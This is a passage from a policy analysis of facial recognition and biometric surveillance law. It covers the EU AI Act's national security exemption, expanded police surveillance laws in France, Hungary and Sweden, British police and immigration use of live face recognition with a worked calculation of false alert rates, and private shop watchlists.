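Data protection law covers the first four customers in any case. The Commission also stresses that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful. A shop that complies fully with the AI Act may therefore still break the GDPR, which separately restricts the use of biometric data.

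Small changes can move a customer from one row to another. If the airport also compares each traveler with a criminal database, such as one run by Interpol, the Commission's draft treats the system as remote identification, which makes it high-risk. The same applies if the bank matches an unknown fraudster's typing rhythm with stored samples, which the draft gives as an example of remote identification. The exception for fraud detection would not help the bank, because it applies only to the rule on creditworthiness.

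In the draft, cameras on a stadium's walls or ceiling that identify offenders after an incident are high-risk, but face recognition at the entrance that looks for banned visitors is not. The Commission's reason is that visitors actively step in front of the entrance camera. Under that reasoning, a shop might avoid the high-risk duties by putting its watchlist check at a turnstile, even though it would still search for every customer's face in a list. This is a weak distinction, since customers would have to pass the camera to get in.

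If the police asked the shop to run live searches for them, the shop would be acting on their behalf, so the ban on live searches by police would apply. The intelligence service has the most freedom. The vendor must make the version it sells to police comply with the Act, but the service has no duties of its own under the Act when it uses that same version.

### The dispute over Article 2(3)

Vogiatzoglou argues that the national security exclusion conflicts with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling on communications data, the Court held that national security takes an activity outside EU law only when the state acts alone, and that EU rules apply once a government imposes obligations on private companies. Article 2(3) does not make this distinction. It excludes national security work "regardless of the type of entity" that carries it out. Vogiatzoglou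 regards the Court's case law as part of EU primary law, which overrides an ordinary regulation such as the AI Act.

A defender of the exclusion could reply that the Court was deciding how far existing EU laws reached. The EU had no obligation to regulate AI, so it could presumably leave some AI uses out of a new law even when companies carry them out. Vogiatzoglou writes only that the provision "arguably" goes against the case law, and she noted in December 2024 that no case on the question had yet reached the Court.

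Her point about data protection is stronger, because it holds even if Article 2(3) is valid. The GDPR and the directive on police data also exclude national security, but the Court reads those exclusions narrowly, so data protection law still applies if an intelligence service runs face searches on footage that a shop or a police force collected. The service would still need a legal basis to use the images, even though Article 2(3) would exempt it from the AI Act's duties on accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

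The limits of national security are also hard to define. The Court distinguishes a serious threat to the state that is present or foreseeable from the general risk of crime and unrest, which belongs to public security. But a vendor has to decide which rules its product must meet before anyone knows what kind of threat it will be used against. Vogiatzoglou reports fears that governments will stretch the exclusion to areas such as border management. She also suspects that few companies will find it profitable to build systems for national security alone, in which case the exclusion would have less effect than its wording suggests.

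Governments justify the national security exemption with Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 of the AI Act relies on that article and adds that international law is the more appropriate framework for military uses. Article 4(2) is a good reason for the EU not to supervise national intelligence services, but a weaker reason to exempt the companies that work for them, and the dispute is mainly about those companies.

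Governments secured a similar exclusion in the Framework Convention on AI, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a human rights organization separate from the EU. Article 3 lets states leave out national security activities. Vogiatzoglou finds this especially difficult to justify because the Council of Europe's main treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, contains no such exclusion. Every EU country has joined that treaty, so a government that violates someone's rights with an AI system remains liable under it.

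### How governments negotiated the exemptions

Investigate Europe, a cross-border team of journalists, analyzed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the EU countries' ambassadors. According to the minutes of a meeting on November 18, 2022, France's representative said the exclusion of security and defense "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. A source who negotiated for the European Parliament said the Parliament's side lost the fight over the exclusion.

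The Parliament also compromised on live face recognition. It called for a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance in June 2023, but the December 2023 agreement departed from that position, as Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* reported. Governments also did not get everything they wanted. France and six other countries pushed for a longer list of crimes, and Greece demanded that any ban exclude prisons and border zones. Denmark wanted to ban emotion recognition only where it created a risk of discrimination.

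These documents are good evidence of what governments asked for, but weaker evidence of what the exemptions will allow. Investigate Europe warned that police with national security concerns could freely use AI surveillance on political protests. That goes further than the Act's text, because the exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for national security, and the Court treats even serious unrest as a matter of public security rather than national security. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told the journalists that the exemptions would have little effect, since national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussels, was less reassured, because oversight usually begins only after a violation.

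### Which rules apply now

The bans in Article 5 and the conditions for live police use have applied since February 2, 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect six days before that date, postponed them. It cites late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the bodies to oversee and certify systems. The duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III, which include remote identification and the software that decides on public benefits, now start on December 2, 2027.

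The Omnibus kept two later deadlines that were already in the 2024 Act. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply. Older AI components of the EU's large databases, such as the Schengen Information System used by police and border guards, have until December 31, 2030.

Article 26(10) is among the postponed provisions, so until December 2027 the Act restricts live face matching by police but does not require them to get approval to search recordings. Those searches depend on national law and the directive on police data, which allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary and where the law authorizes it. In December 2024, Giannini and Tas found that many countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, had merely copied the directive's wording into national law. European data protection regulators consider this wording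 too imprecise to authorize such searches.

Older systems get more time, and some may never have to comply. A police force that starts using a face search program before December 2, 2027, can run it until August 2030 without following the approval rule, unless someone significantly changes the system's design. Private companies have no final deadline for their older systems. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rule covers those systems only if someone substantially modifies them after the December 2027 date. A shop that installs face recognition in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties indefinitely. Those duties would depend on a change in design, so adding names to the watchlist or giving another company access would probably not trigger them.

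## How have European governments used the police exceptions?

France, Hungary and Sweden have passed laws since 2023 that give police more automated ways to watch public places. Only Sweden wrote its law to fit the AI Act's exceptions for live face recognition. France has been testing software that detects events instead of identifying people, so the ban on live identification does not apply. Hungary allowed face recognition for minor offenses, which none of the exceptions cover.

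| | France | Hungary | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed first | Software that detects set events in camera images at sports, leisure and cultural events | Face matching for crimes, and for minor offenses that carry a jail term | No live face recognition under the AI Act's exceptions |
| Added | Other events, permanently exposed places, a later end date | All minor offenses, including attending a banned assembly | Live face recognition for victims, threats to life and serious crimes |
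| Who approved the change | Parliament, though the Constitutional Council struck down one extension | Parliament, within 24 hours | Parliament, after a committee report |
| Who approves each use | A prefect, the state's local representative | Police connect to the matching system themselves | A prosecutor or a court |

### France: a trial with a moving end date

France's 2023 law on the Paris Olympics allowed a trial of software that analyzed images from CCTV and drones at large events. The software could look only for predetermined events that might indicate terrorism or a serious threat to people's safety, and alert security staff in real time. The Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, upheld the trial with one reservation, a binding condition on how officials apply it, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17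 mai 2023* (2023). A 2026 bill in the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, describes such software as detecting behaviors, suspicious objects and crowd movements without biometric surveillance.

Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, recall that their organization, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), criticized the trial as prohibited under the AI Act and as a step toward making exceptional surveillance normal. The claim that it is prohibited is hard to defend under the ban on live identification, because software that reports a crowd surge does not identify anyone. The claim about making surveillance normal is a prediction about later laws, and France has since passed two that extend the trial.

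Authorities interpreted the risks that justified the software broadly. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that campaigns against the technology, notes that they found such risks at Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. A large concert is a plausible terrorist target, so these uses were probably within the law, but they show how little the stated purpose limited the software's use.

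An official committee evaluated the trial after the Olympics and criticized the software's effectiveness and usefulness, according to La Quadrature du Net. A member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, who was reporting on a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in France, told colleagues that the evaluations did not allow definitive conclusions and that the 2023 law had left too little time to prepare. Opponents wanted to end the trial because it had not shown its worth, while supporters wanted to extend it until it produced a clearer answer.

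Parliament tried three times to extend the trial, which was due to end on March 31, 2025. It first attached an extension to a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck this down on April 24, 2025, because an amendment must be at least indirectly linked to its bill, and the Council found no such link. The ruling concerned parliamentary procedure, so lawmakers could still pass the same extension in a more relevant bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025) later cited the decision in a submission to the Council on another law.

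The law on the 2030 Winter Olympics extended the trial to December 31, 2027, more than two years before the Games. The member reporting on the bill had noticed this gap and defended it, arguing that an experiment should not go on forever. During the debate, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), an opponent objected that private companies wrote the algorithms without real public control. The opponent also said that some towns had already acquired such software, although the law allowed it only for events like the Olympics. If so, those towns had broken the law.

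The third attempt came months later, in a public order law known as Ripost. Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N°CL318*, proposed deleting the extension, citing the evaluations, and the Assemblée's law committee agreed in June. The government restored the extension in July. In *Amendement N°907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026), it argued that the purposes would stay strictly the same and that testing the software in more varied and frequent settings would make the final evaluation more useful. Socialist and Green members tried to keep the 2027 end date. According to the Assemblée nationale, the Greens wrote that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked. Both groups lost, and the adopted text moved the end date to December 31, 2030. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on August 14, 2026, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"*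 (2026) reported, and the video provision survived as Article 50.

The law both extended and widened the trial. According to the final text published by the Sénat, the software may now cover any kind of event that is particularly exposed to the listed risks. The government gave an international summit as an example. The software may also cover buildings and places open to the public that are exposed to these risks permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister decides which places qualify, and the government's example was a tourist site.

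An authorization lasts up to one month at events and up to three months where exceptional circumstances create the risk, and both are renewable. At a permanently exposed place, it lasts as long as the authorization for the cameras themselves. La Quadrature du Net mentions only the three-month limit and warns that renewals could make the surveillance almost permanent. At permanently exposed places, the law already allows almost permanent surveillance without repeated renewals. Officials must suspend an authorization once its conditions no longer hold, but this is a weak limit where the risk is permanent by definition.

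Lawmakers did not change the purpose. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale would have let shops use similar software solely to prevent theft, a purpose unrelated to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The Assemblée adopted it, but the joint committee of the two houses dropped it from the Ripost law. The Assemblée had passed a separate bill with the same aim earlier in 2026, but that bill has since stalled.

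### Hungary: from serious cases to jaywalking

Hungary already had a national face recognition system, run by the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. Its database holds face templates made from photographs in identity cards, passports and driver's licenses, along with criminal and asylum records. Police could use it for minor offenses, called infractions, only if the offense carried a jail term, according to EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the prohibition of real-time remote*. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, wrote the analysis to persuade EU regulators to act.

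On March 18, 2025, Hungary's parliament changed three laws within 24 hours and without public debate. The first change banned assemblies that violate the child protection law's prohibition on "depicting or promoting homosexuality," which in effect banned Budapest Pride. The second made taking part in such an assembly an infraction punishable by a fine. The third let police use face recognition for any infraction, including joining a banned march or jaywalking. The changes took effect on April 15.

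Hungarian law provides two ways to match a face. In the standard procedure, police send an image to the institute, where two experts must independently agree on a match. For infractions, police can connect to the system directly and submit a still image. The software returns codes for the five closest faces in the database, and police decide which of them, if any, is the suspect. They then request the photographs from the government registers. This faster procedure doesn't require two experts to agree, even though the database includes people who are not suspected of anything. The five faces may well include a lookalike, and the officer choosing among them has an interest in solving the case.

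EDRi argues that this procedure breaches Article 5(1)(h). Its argument depends partly on whether the identification happens in real time. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a delay is significant enough to take a search outside the ban at least when the person has probably left the place. If an officer photographed a marcher, submitted the image and received five candidates while the march was still passing, that would be live identification in substance, even though the software compares a still image. If the officer instead took the image from a recording a week later, the search would be retrospective. The Hungarian law does not rule out either kind of search.

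EDRi concludes that Hungary's law itself permits banned uses. That reading is persuasive, but it does not establish that police identify people during demonstrations. EDRi inferred that police could connect on the spot and that the images would come from police video, and it filed a freedom of information request to check. Evidence of how long a search takes and when police run it would make the case against Hungary much stronger.

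The second point is whether policing infractions counts as law enforcement, since the ban covers only that purpose and an infraction is not formally a crime. EDRi has the stronger argument that it does. Otherwise, people suspected of trivial offenses would have less protection than suspected murderers. Hungarian data protection law classes infraction proceedings as law enforcement, and European courts consider the nature of an offense and its penalty as well as its national label. Organizing a banned assembly is also a crime in Hungary, punishable by up to a year in prison, and a search for the organizers would scan the faces of ordinary participants too.

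If both points hold, Hungary cannot rely on the exceptions, because attending a march is not among the 16 listed kinds of crime. If the searches count as retrospective, however, the Act places few limits on them until its postponed rules start to apply in December 2027. A challenge before then would have to rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ECNL's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025) also invokes, or on the directive on police data. Under the directive, Hungary would have to show that searching a national face database is strictly necessary to impose a fine.

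The government presented the assembly ban as a way to protect children. According to Prabu and Wisniak, it had not invoked the national security exclusion by February 2026, although it had supported France's push for a broad one. Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 despite the ban, and tens of thousands of people took to the streets. Prabu and Wisniak write that Hungary deployed face recognition against protesters, but they do not describe a particular search or name anyone police identified with it. In February 2026, ECNL and two other civil liberties groups were still urging the Commission to start infringement proceedings, through which it can take a member state to court for breaking EU law.

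### Sweden: a law written for the exceptions

Sweden's parliament approved live face recognition in 2026 after years of gang violence. Gang shootings had killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30 over three years, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. The law took effect on July 1 and applies to the police and the Security Service.

Swedish police may use real-time facial recognition to find victims and prevent imminent threats to life, much as the AI Act allows, but they may look for a missing person only if that person might be the victim of a crime. According to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, they may also look for people suspected on reasonable grounds of a serious crime that can carry four years or more in prison, and for people already sentenced for such a crime. This includes attempts, preparation and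 conspiracy if they can carry the same penalty. The crime must also be one of the 16 kinds listed in the AI Act.

Each use needs a permit from a prosecutor or a court. Under the statute in Svensk författningssamling (2026), the official collection of Swedish laws, a permit lasts at most a month and may cover no larger area than is absolutely necessary. The prosecutor must revoke it immediately if the reasons no longer hold, and police must report anything that might affect that decision. If a delay would be dangerous, police can start before getting a permit under the Act's 24-hour rule, but they must document their reasons. Biometric Update gives the example of a suspect who might leave the country. Sweden's privacy regulator supervises the system.

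The prosecutors' role is the weakest part of this arrangement. The AI Act requires an independent decision, and a prosecutor who wants to solve a case is less obviously independent than a judge. The Green Party's Riksdag motion *med anledning av prop. 2025/26:150 Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning* asked for a safer permit procedure, a time limit on the law and an evaluation of how police applied it. The justice committee recommended rejecting all such motions, and members of the Left, Centre and Green parties recorded reservations, according to the Riksdag. Sweden thus has stricter conditions for each use than France but no date on which parliament must reconsider the law.

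Less than a month after the face recognition law, the Riksdag approved changes to the rules for comparing faces and fingerprints in investigations. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2018:1693) om polisens behandling av personuppgifter* (2026) allows the National Forensic Centre, on a prosecutor's decision, to compare these with registers kept under the law on foreigners' data. Immigration authorities collected the photographs and fingerprints in those registers, often from people not suspected of any crime. This reuse of data has little to do with live cameras, and the AI Act's list of 16 crimes does not restrict it.

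### Which of these is function creep?

Sweden is the clearest example of a government extending police powers through legislation. The government proposed a specific new power, opponents had time to file objections, and parliament voted on how police would use it. Even people who think the law unwise know what it permits and which parties supported it.

Hungary's law is also a legislated extension, even though parliament rushed it through, because the text openly extends face recognition to all infractions. It may still be unlawful, since EU law overrides national law where the two conflict. The law describes searches of still images. If police have turned these searches into live identification at marches, that would be function creep, because parliament did not vote on that change.

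The French trial comes closest to function creep in Koops's sense. Its stated purpose has not changed since 2023 and the law still calls it an experiment, but it has grown from a temporary measure for events into one that can run at a permanently exposed site for as long as the cameras do. Parliament approved every extension, so on the narrower definition it is a legislated extension. But lawmakers who voted for a longer experiment may not have realized they were approving something close to a permanent system in some places.

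## How did public CCTV become a face recognition network?

France, Hungary and Sweden passed laws to give their police new ways to watch public places. British police have used live face recognition for about ten years without a specific law for it, relying instead on general police powers and data protection law. They never needed an exception to the EU AI Act, which does not apply in Britain because it has left the EU. Ministers later paid for more of the technology.

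### From street cameras to face searches

British councils installed street cameras in large numbers in the 1990s. IRA bombs in the City of London in 1992 and 1993 led police to surround the financial district with checkpoints and cameras. In 1993, cameras in a shopping center near Liverpool recorded two boys leading away James Bulger, a toddler they then murdered. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration, offered councils grants for cameras, and in 1994 Parliament gave councils an explicit power to run them to prevent crime and help its victims. The 1994 act did not address face recognition software.

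Police forces then decided for themselves how to use live face recognition, choosing the events, drawing up the watchlists and writing the rules in internal policies. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), a submission by a British civil liberties group, refers to deployments at the Notting Hill Carnival in London, a 2017 remembrance service and the 2023 British Grand Prix. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had left its officers too much discretion, and a challenge to the London force's policy later reached the High Court, but police use continued to grow.

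In most of these live deployments, police parked a van with its own cameras instead of using a town's existing CCTV, and officers nearby stopped people whom the software matched. Officers also take faces from stored CCTV footage and search for them in the Police National Database, so a council camera can supply faces for these searches without being modified. Wilding and Hymas report in *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database* that the Police National Database holds about 16 million images of people police have arrested, including hundreds of thousands who were never charged or were cleared in court.

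The Home Office expected early on that other organizations would want the software. Biometric Update's *Home Office plans to invest $6.4m to provide police with facial recognition* reports that in 2017 the department sought a supplier of face matching for police first and other public bodies later. Extending the software to users whom officials had openly planned for is not function creep, although few members of the public would have known of the plan because few read contract notices.

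### Vans, fixed cameras and phones

Ministers began to push for wider use of face recognition in 2024. After anti-immigrant riots that summer, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced that its use would expand, and a year later the home secretary provided ten vans for seven forces, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Bedfordshire's police have lent their vans to neighboring Cambridgeshire's. In early 2026 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced a national rollout, Morning Star's *Live facial recognition tech to be rolled out across Britain* reported. The government has since put £11 million into tripling the number of vans, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

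Ministers decided how many vans to buy, but each force still decides where to use them and whom to look for. Dorset Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition* (2026), for example, is an internal policy owned by the force's intelligence directorate. Practice varies as a result. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, audited a sample of forces in England and Wales and found mixed results, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

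London's Metropolitan Police went further by testing fixed live face recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026. Fixed cameras stay in place between operations, so each further use costs less than sending a van. The pilot led to 173 arrests, about seven a week, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap.

Some officers can also photograph a person with their phones and use an app to look for a match. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* found that the South Wales and Gwent forces had adopted such an app and that London's force planned to test one. A West Midlands officer told the force's ethics committee that police could use the app at a protest if they reasonably believed a group would cause disruption. That standard is looser than suspicion of a particular crime, and it could let police identify people at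 a protest before any of them has done anything wrong.

The forces, not Parliament, chose to adopt these phone searches. The Home Office told Liberty Investigates that it did not plan to introduce them nationally. But according to The Stack's *UK national facial matching service*, the department has planned to add face checks to the system that lets 35 forces and immigration units check fingerprints on mobile devices.

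### What the Croydon crime figures can show

The Home Office credits the cameras with reducing crime as well as leading to arrests. It cites police figures that show crime in the area fell 10.5 percent from the year before, and offenses linked to violence against women and girls fell 21 percent. These figures do not show that the cameras caused the fall, because they compare the area only with itself a year earlier.

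Crime might have fallen without the cameras. If, for example, it had dropped by 8 percent over the same months in similar town centers without cameras, only 2.5 points of Croydon's fall would be left for the cameras and other local factors to explain. Police also tend to put cameras where crime has recently been high, and crime often falls after an unusually bad year.

Officers have to be nearby to respond to alerts, and extra officers on a street can deter crime even if the cameras never find anyone. Some offenders may also have moved a few streets away, which would lower crime in the monitored area but raise it nearby. The figure for violence against women and girls is even harder to interpret, because many of these offenses happen at home and victims do not report all of them.

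Introducing the cameras at different times in several similar areas would give a better test. The 173 arrests are firmer evidence that the cameras find wanted people, although police would have caught some of them without the cameras. Weighing those arrests against the intrusion on the public would also require the number of faces scanned and the number of people wrongly stopped, which the Home Office did not give alongside the crime figures.

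### Searches of passport and visa photographs

Police have also used face recognition on photographs that people provided to travel. Wilding and Hymas found through a freedom of information request that forces had been searching the passport database since at least 2019. The forces ran 391 searches over five years, more than 300 of them in the first nine months of 2023. The Passport Office considered each request separately, and the Home Office said it allowed searches only for the most serious offenses. In October 2023 the policing minister, Chris Philp, proposed using passport photographs to investigate all burglaries, thefts and shoplifting.

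This number is small compared with the thousands of searches police run against arrest photographs every year. But each passport search covered 46 million people who had no reason to think police would search their photographs. If one comparison in a million were wrong, a single search would produce about 46 false matches. David Davis, a Conservative MP, objected that people had not provided the data for this purpose. Tony Porter, a former surveillance camera commissioner, called it "problematic" that police searched the photographs without the holders' knowledge.

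The Home Office's *Handling facial image search requests from Law Enforcement Organisations* (2025) set rules for these searches in September 2025, at least six years after the searches began. Under the current version (2026), police must first try every other reasonable way of identifying the person. A search must serve national security, prevent a serious risk to life or concern a serious crime. A serious crime is any sexual offense, or an act that could normally bring at least two years in prison and involves violence, grooming, online crime or substantial financial gain. Two officials must confirm a match before police receive it. Ordinary shoplifting would not qualify, so these rules are narrower than Philp's proposal.

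For passport photographs, the Home Office relies on the Royal Prerogative, powers that ministers hold without an act of Parliament. For immigration photographs, it can cite a 1999 act and later regulations. The passport searches fit Koops's definition of function creep well because officials changed the database's purpose without announcing it. The published rules made the change public, but Parliament still did not vote on it.

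Later rules let the Home Office's own officers use the photographs for more purposes. In August, the Home Office (2026) issued guidance that allows immigration, border and passport fraud officers to request searches for border security, immigration or nationality work. They may also search to find out whether someone has "obtained or sought anything to which the person is not legally entitled". This wording would cover many kinds of suspected fraud, however small. Elsewhere, the guidance limits searches to serious crime, national security and the protection of life, so officers could reasonably disagree about whether a minor case qualifies.

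### Live face recognition for immigration enforcement

In November 2025 the Home Office began testing live face recognition at Holyhead, a Welsh port that receives ferries from Ireland. It borrowed staff and equipment from South Wales and Greater Manchester police, according to PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025). Police had already paid to develop this capacity, so trying it for immigration cost little. Immigration Enforcement (2025), the part of the Home Office that finds and removes people without a right to stay, announced a second trial there for February 2026.

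The watchlist grew between the trials. At first it could include only people under a deportation order, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with PoC at ports*. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) added people wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime. Officials described the main purpose of both versions as law enforcement.

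The October 2026 policy extends live facial recognition to administrative enforcement, in which officials act against breaches of immigration rules without treating them as crimes. It restricts who may be on a watchlist, requires officials to justify each deployment, and bars officers from taking enforcement action based solely on an alert. McConvey (2026), in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*, reported that the rules also cover cooperation with police and accuracy thresholds. The Dispute Index's summary of the policy, *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), points out that written safeguards do not show how deployments work in practice.

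The Home Office needs both a legal power to use the cameras and a basis for handling the data. Immigration Enforcement's *IE LFR Legal Mandate* bases the power to use the cameras on "implied powers" in the Immigration Act 1971, meaning powers that the act does not state but that officials consider necessary to carry it out. Parliament could not have debated live face recognition in 1971. Data handling in criminal cases falls under the law enforcement part of the Data Protection Act 2018, and in administrative cases it falls under the UK's version of the GDPR and the general part of the act. The government justified the first trials mainly by citing crime, and within a year it had extended live face recognition to cases outside criminal law.

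Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called the extension of face recognition to administrative breaches a difference in kind and accused the Home Office of quietly preparing a "massive expansion". The policy was published, so "quietly" is fair only in that Parliament did not vote on it. His objection to the change of purpose is stronger, because finding someone whose visa has expired does not justify as much intrusion on passers-by as finding someone wanted for a violent crime.

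Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, pointed to past errors in eVisas, the online records of a person's immigration status. She warned that watchlists drawn from the same databases could lead officers to stop people by mistake. Better face matching would not solve this, because the software could correctly recognize someone whose record is wrong. An officer who compared only the two photographs would not catch the error.

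IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Home Office was considering wider use of facial recognition at transport hubs and public events. Cameras there would scan far more people with no connection to immigration than cameras at a ferry terminal do. Tech Times UK's *UK Could Use Facial Recognition Cameras to Identify Visa Overstayers* (2026) reported that the search might include people who had overstayed their visas.

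### How many alerts would be wrong?

The Home Office's first immigration trial had to keep its false alert rate, the share of all passers-by wrongly flagged as being on the watchlist, below 1 in 1,000. The true recognition rate is the share of passing watchlist members whom the system correctly flags. Immigration Enforcement gives the example of a system that flags nine out of ten.

Let *f* be the false alert rate, *r* the true recognition rate and *p* the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. Wrong alerts then make up this share of all alerts:

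*f* / (*f* + *r* × *p*)

With *f* at its limit of 0.1 percent and *r* at 90 percent, a crowd of 100,000 people would produce the following alerts.

| Watchlist members in the crowd | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1 in 100) | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 10 (1 in 10,000) | 9 | 100 | 92% |

The software is equally accurate in every row. When wanted people are rare, most alerts are wrong because almost everyone who passes could trigger a false alert and only a few people could trigger a correct one. So a system can meet the limit of 1 in 1,000 and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

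A good system may have a false alert rate far below the limit. If the rate were a tenth of the limit, the crowd with ten wanted people would produce ten false alerts and nine correct ones. Officers compare the two images before they approach anyone, so a false alert does not always lead to a wrongful stop. However, an officer who expects the software to be right may be slow to dismiss an alert, and a person who resembles someone on the list may be flagged repeatedly.

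People under deportation orders are probably rarer in a railway station crowd than at a port, so moving cameras from a port to a station would probably raise the percentage of alerts that are wrong. Adding visa overstayers to the watchlist could lower that percentage, since more of the people passing would be on the list. But a longer list would also tend to produce more wrong alerts in total.

### The plan of November 4, 2026

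In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on new laws for police face recognition. The Home Office's *Options assessment* describes the current oversight, which several bodies share, as a "patchwork" that is hard to understand. Home Office research in 2025 found that 64 percent of people supported police use and 11 percent opposed it, according to POST, Parliament's office for science and technology. Liberty, a human rights group, asked the government to stop expanding police use during the consultation, Computer Weekly reported, but the government kept buying face recognition vans.

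In its response, the Home Office proposed a law with four main elements.

- A new watchdog would advise on standards and monitor compliance. In extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology.
- Police use would have to be "intelligence led" and proportionate, so that forces use face recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be present in an area.
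- A legal code of practice would set rules for all police forces.
- A separate code would cover private businesses that use face recognition against crime, including shops.

The Home Office also promised independent tests for bias by age, gender or race. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the planned law beyond law enforcement to "other public bodies", which would allow Parliament to set limits for immigration officials too.

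The "intelligence led" test may do little if lawmakers adopt it as announced. If one Londoner in 1,000 were on a watchlist, a street that 5,000 people use in a day would have about five of them on it, and an officer could honestly say that wanted people might be there. A stricter test would require specific information that a particular person is likely to appear. It would also raise the share of wanted people in the crowd, which would reduce the share of alerts that are wrong. Unlike Sweden's law, the Home Office's announcement does not mention a permit for each use or a list of eligible crimes.

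The code for private businesses is new, since the consultation focused on law enforcement. *Two cameras, two rules* (Page, 2026) had argued that the reform should cover private users because shops and police both use live face recognition in public places. William Webster, the government's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, welcomed the wider scope but asked how the code would be enforced on businesses. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asked who would judge whether a technology works and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Webster's own post had been vacant for almost a year before he took it up in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

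Parliament has not yet voted on any of this. Webster expects the provisions in a Police Reform Bill, and the Home Office estimated in 2025 that new laws would take about two years to pass. By then many more forces will have vans, trained staff and arrests to defend. Under Volokh's account of slippery slopes, that would make a strict law harder to pass than it would have been before the first trial. But the delay also lets lawmakers use evidence from real deployments, if forces publish enough of it.

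### Mall cameras in Hong Kong

Webster thinks face recognition is likely to become part of existing camera networks, and Hong Kong has moved further in that direction. In 2024 its police launched SmartView, a program to prevent and detect crime with new street cameras. The police have also connected other organizations' cameras, including those in shopping malls. In 2025 officials set out plans to have about 60,000 cameras by 2028 and to use face recognition to find suspects.

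Hong Kong's privacy law normally stops an organization from using personal data for a new purpose without consent, but it exempts uses that help prevent or detect crime if applying the rule would be likely to prejudice that work. A mall can therefore give police footage that it recorded for its own security, and its cameras can help police look for a face across the city. British police can also obtain footage from private owners, but they usually ask for it after a crime, which limits how many people each request exposes.

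## Do shops and venues keep face recognition to theft and safety?

Shops and venues also run their own face recognition, usually to keep out thieves and violent customers. The same cameras and software can look for any face the owner adds to the watchlist, so the system's purpose depends on who is on that list.

### How a private watchlist works

Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes how the company, which franchises more than 300 supermarkets in New Zealand, adds people to a watchlist. After an incident, trained staff copy the person's face from the store's own CCTV footage to the watchlist if two of them agree that the person qualifies and that the image is good enough. Staff may list someone who has assaulted, threatened or abused people in the store, damaged property, stolen or tried to steal high-value items, or returned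 despite a ban for such behavior. They may also list an accomplice, such as a getaway driver. They may not list anyone under 18 or a vulnerable person. Offenders stay on the list for up to two years and accomplices for three months.

The software compares every visitor with this list. If it finds no match, it deletes the image and the template within 60 seconds. If it finds a match, two trained staff must compare the images before anyone acts. The stores give data to police only when the law requires it.

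Staff need only a reasonable belief, supported by evidence, to add someone to the watchlist. No police officer or court has to find that the person did anything wrong, and anyone who wants their face removed must first ask the store that added it.

Each Foodstuffs North Island store keeps its own watchlist. A shared list would catch a thief who moves to another branch, but it would also spread one store's mistake to all the others. Foodstuffs South Island planned to host and manage its software centrally, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*. Central hosting would make it easier to start sharing lists, though it does not mean that stores share them.

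### Madison Square Garden's lawyer ban

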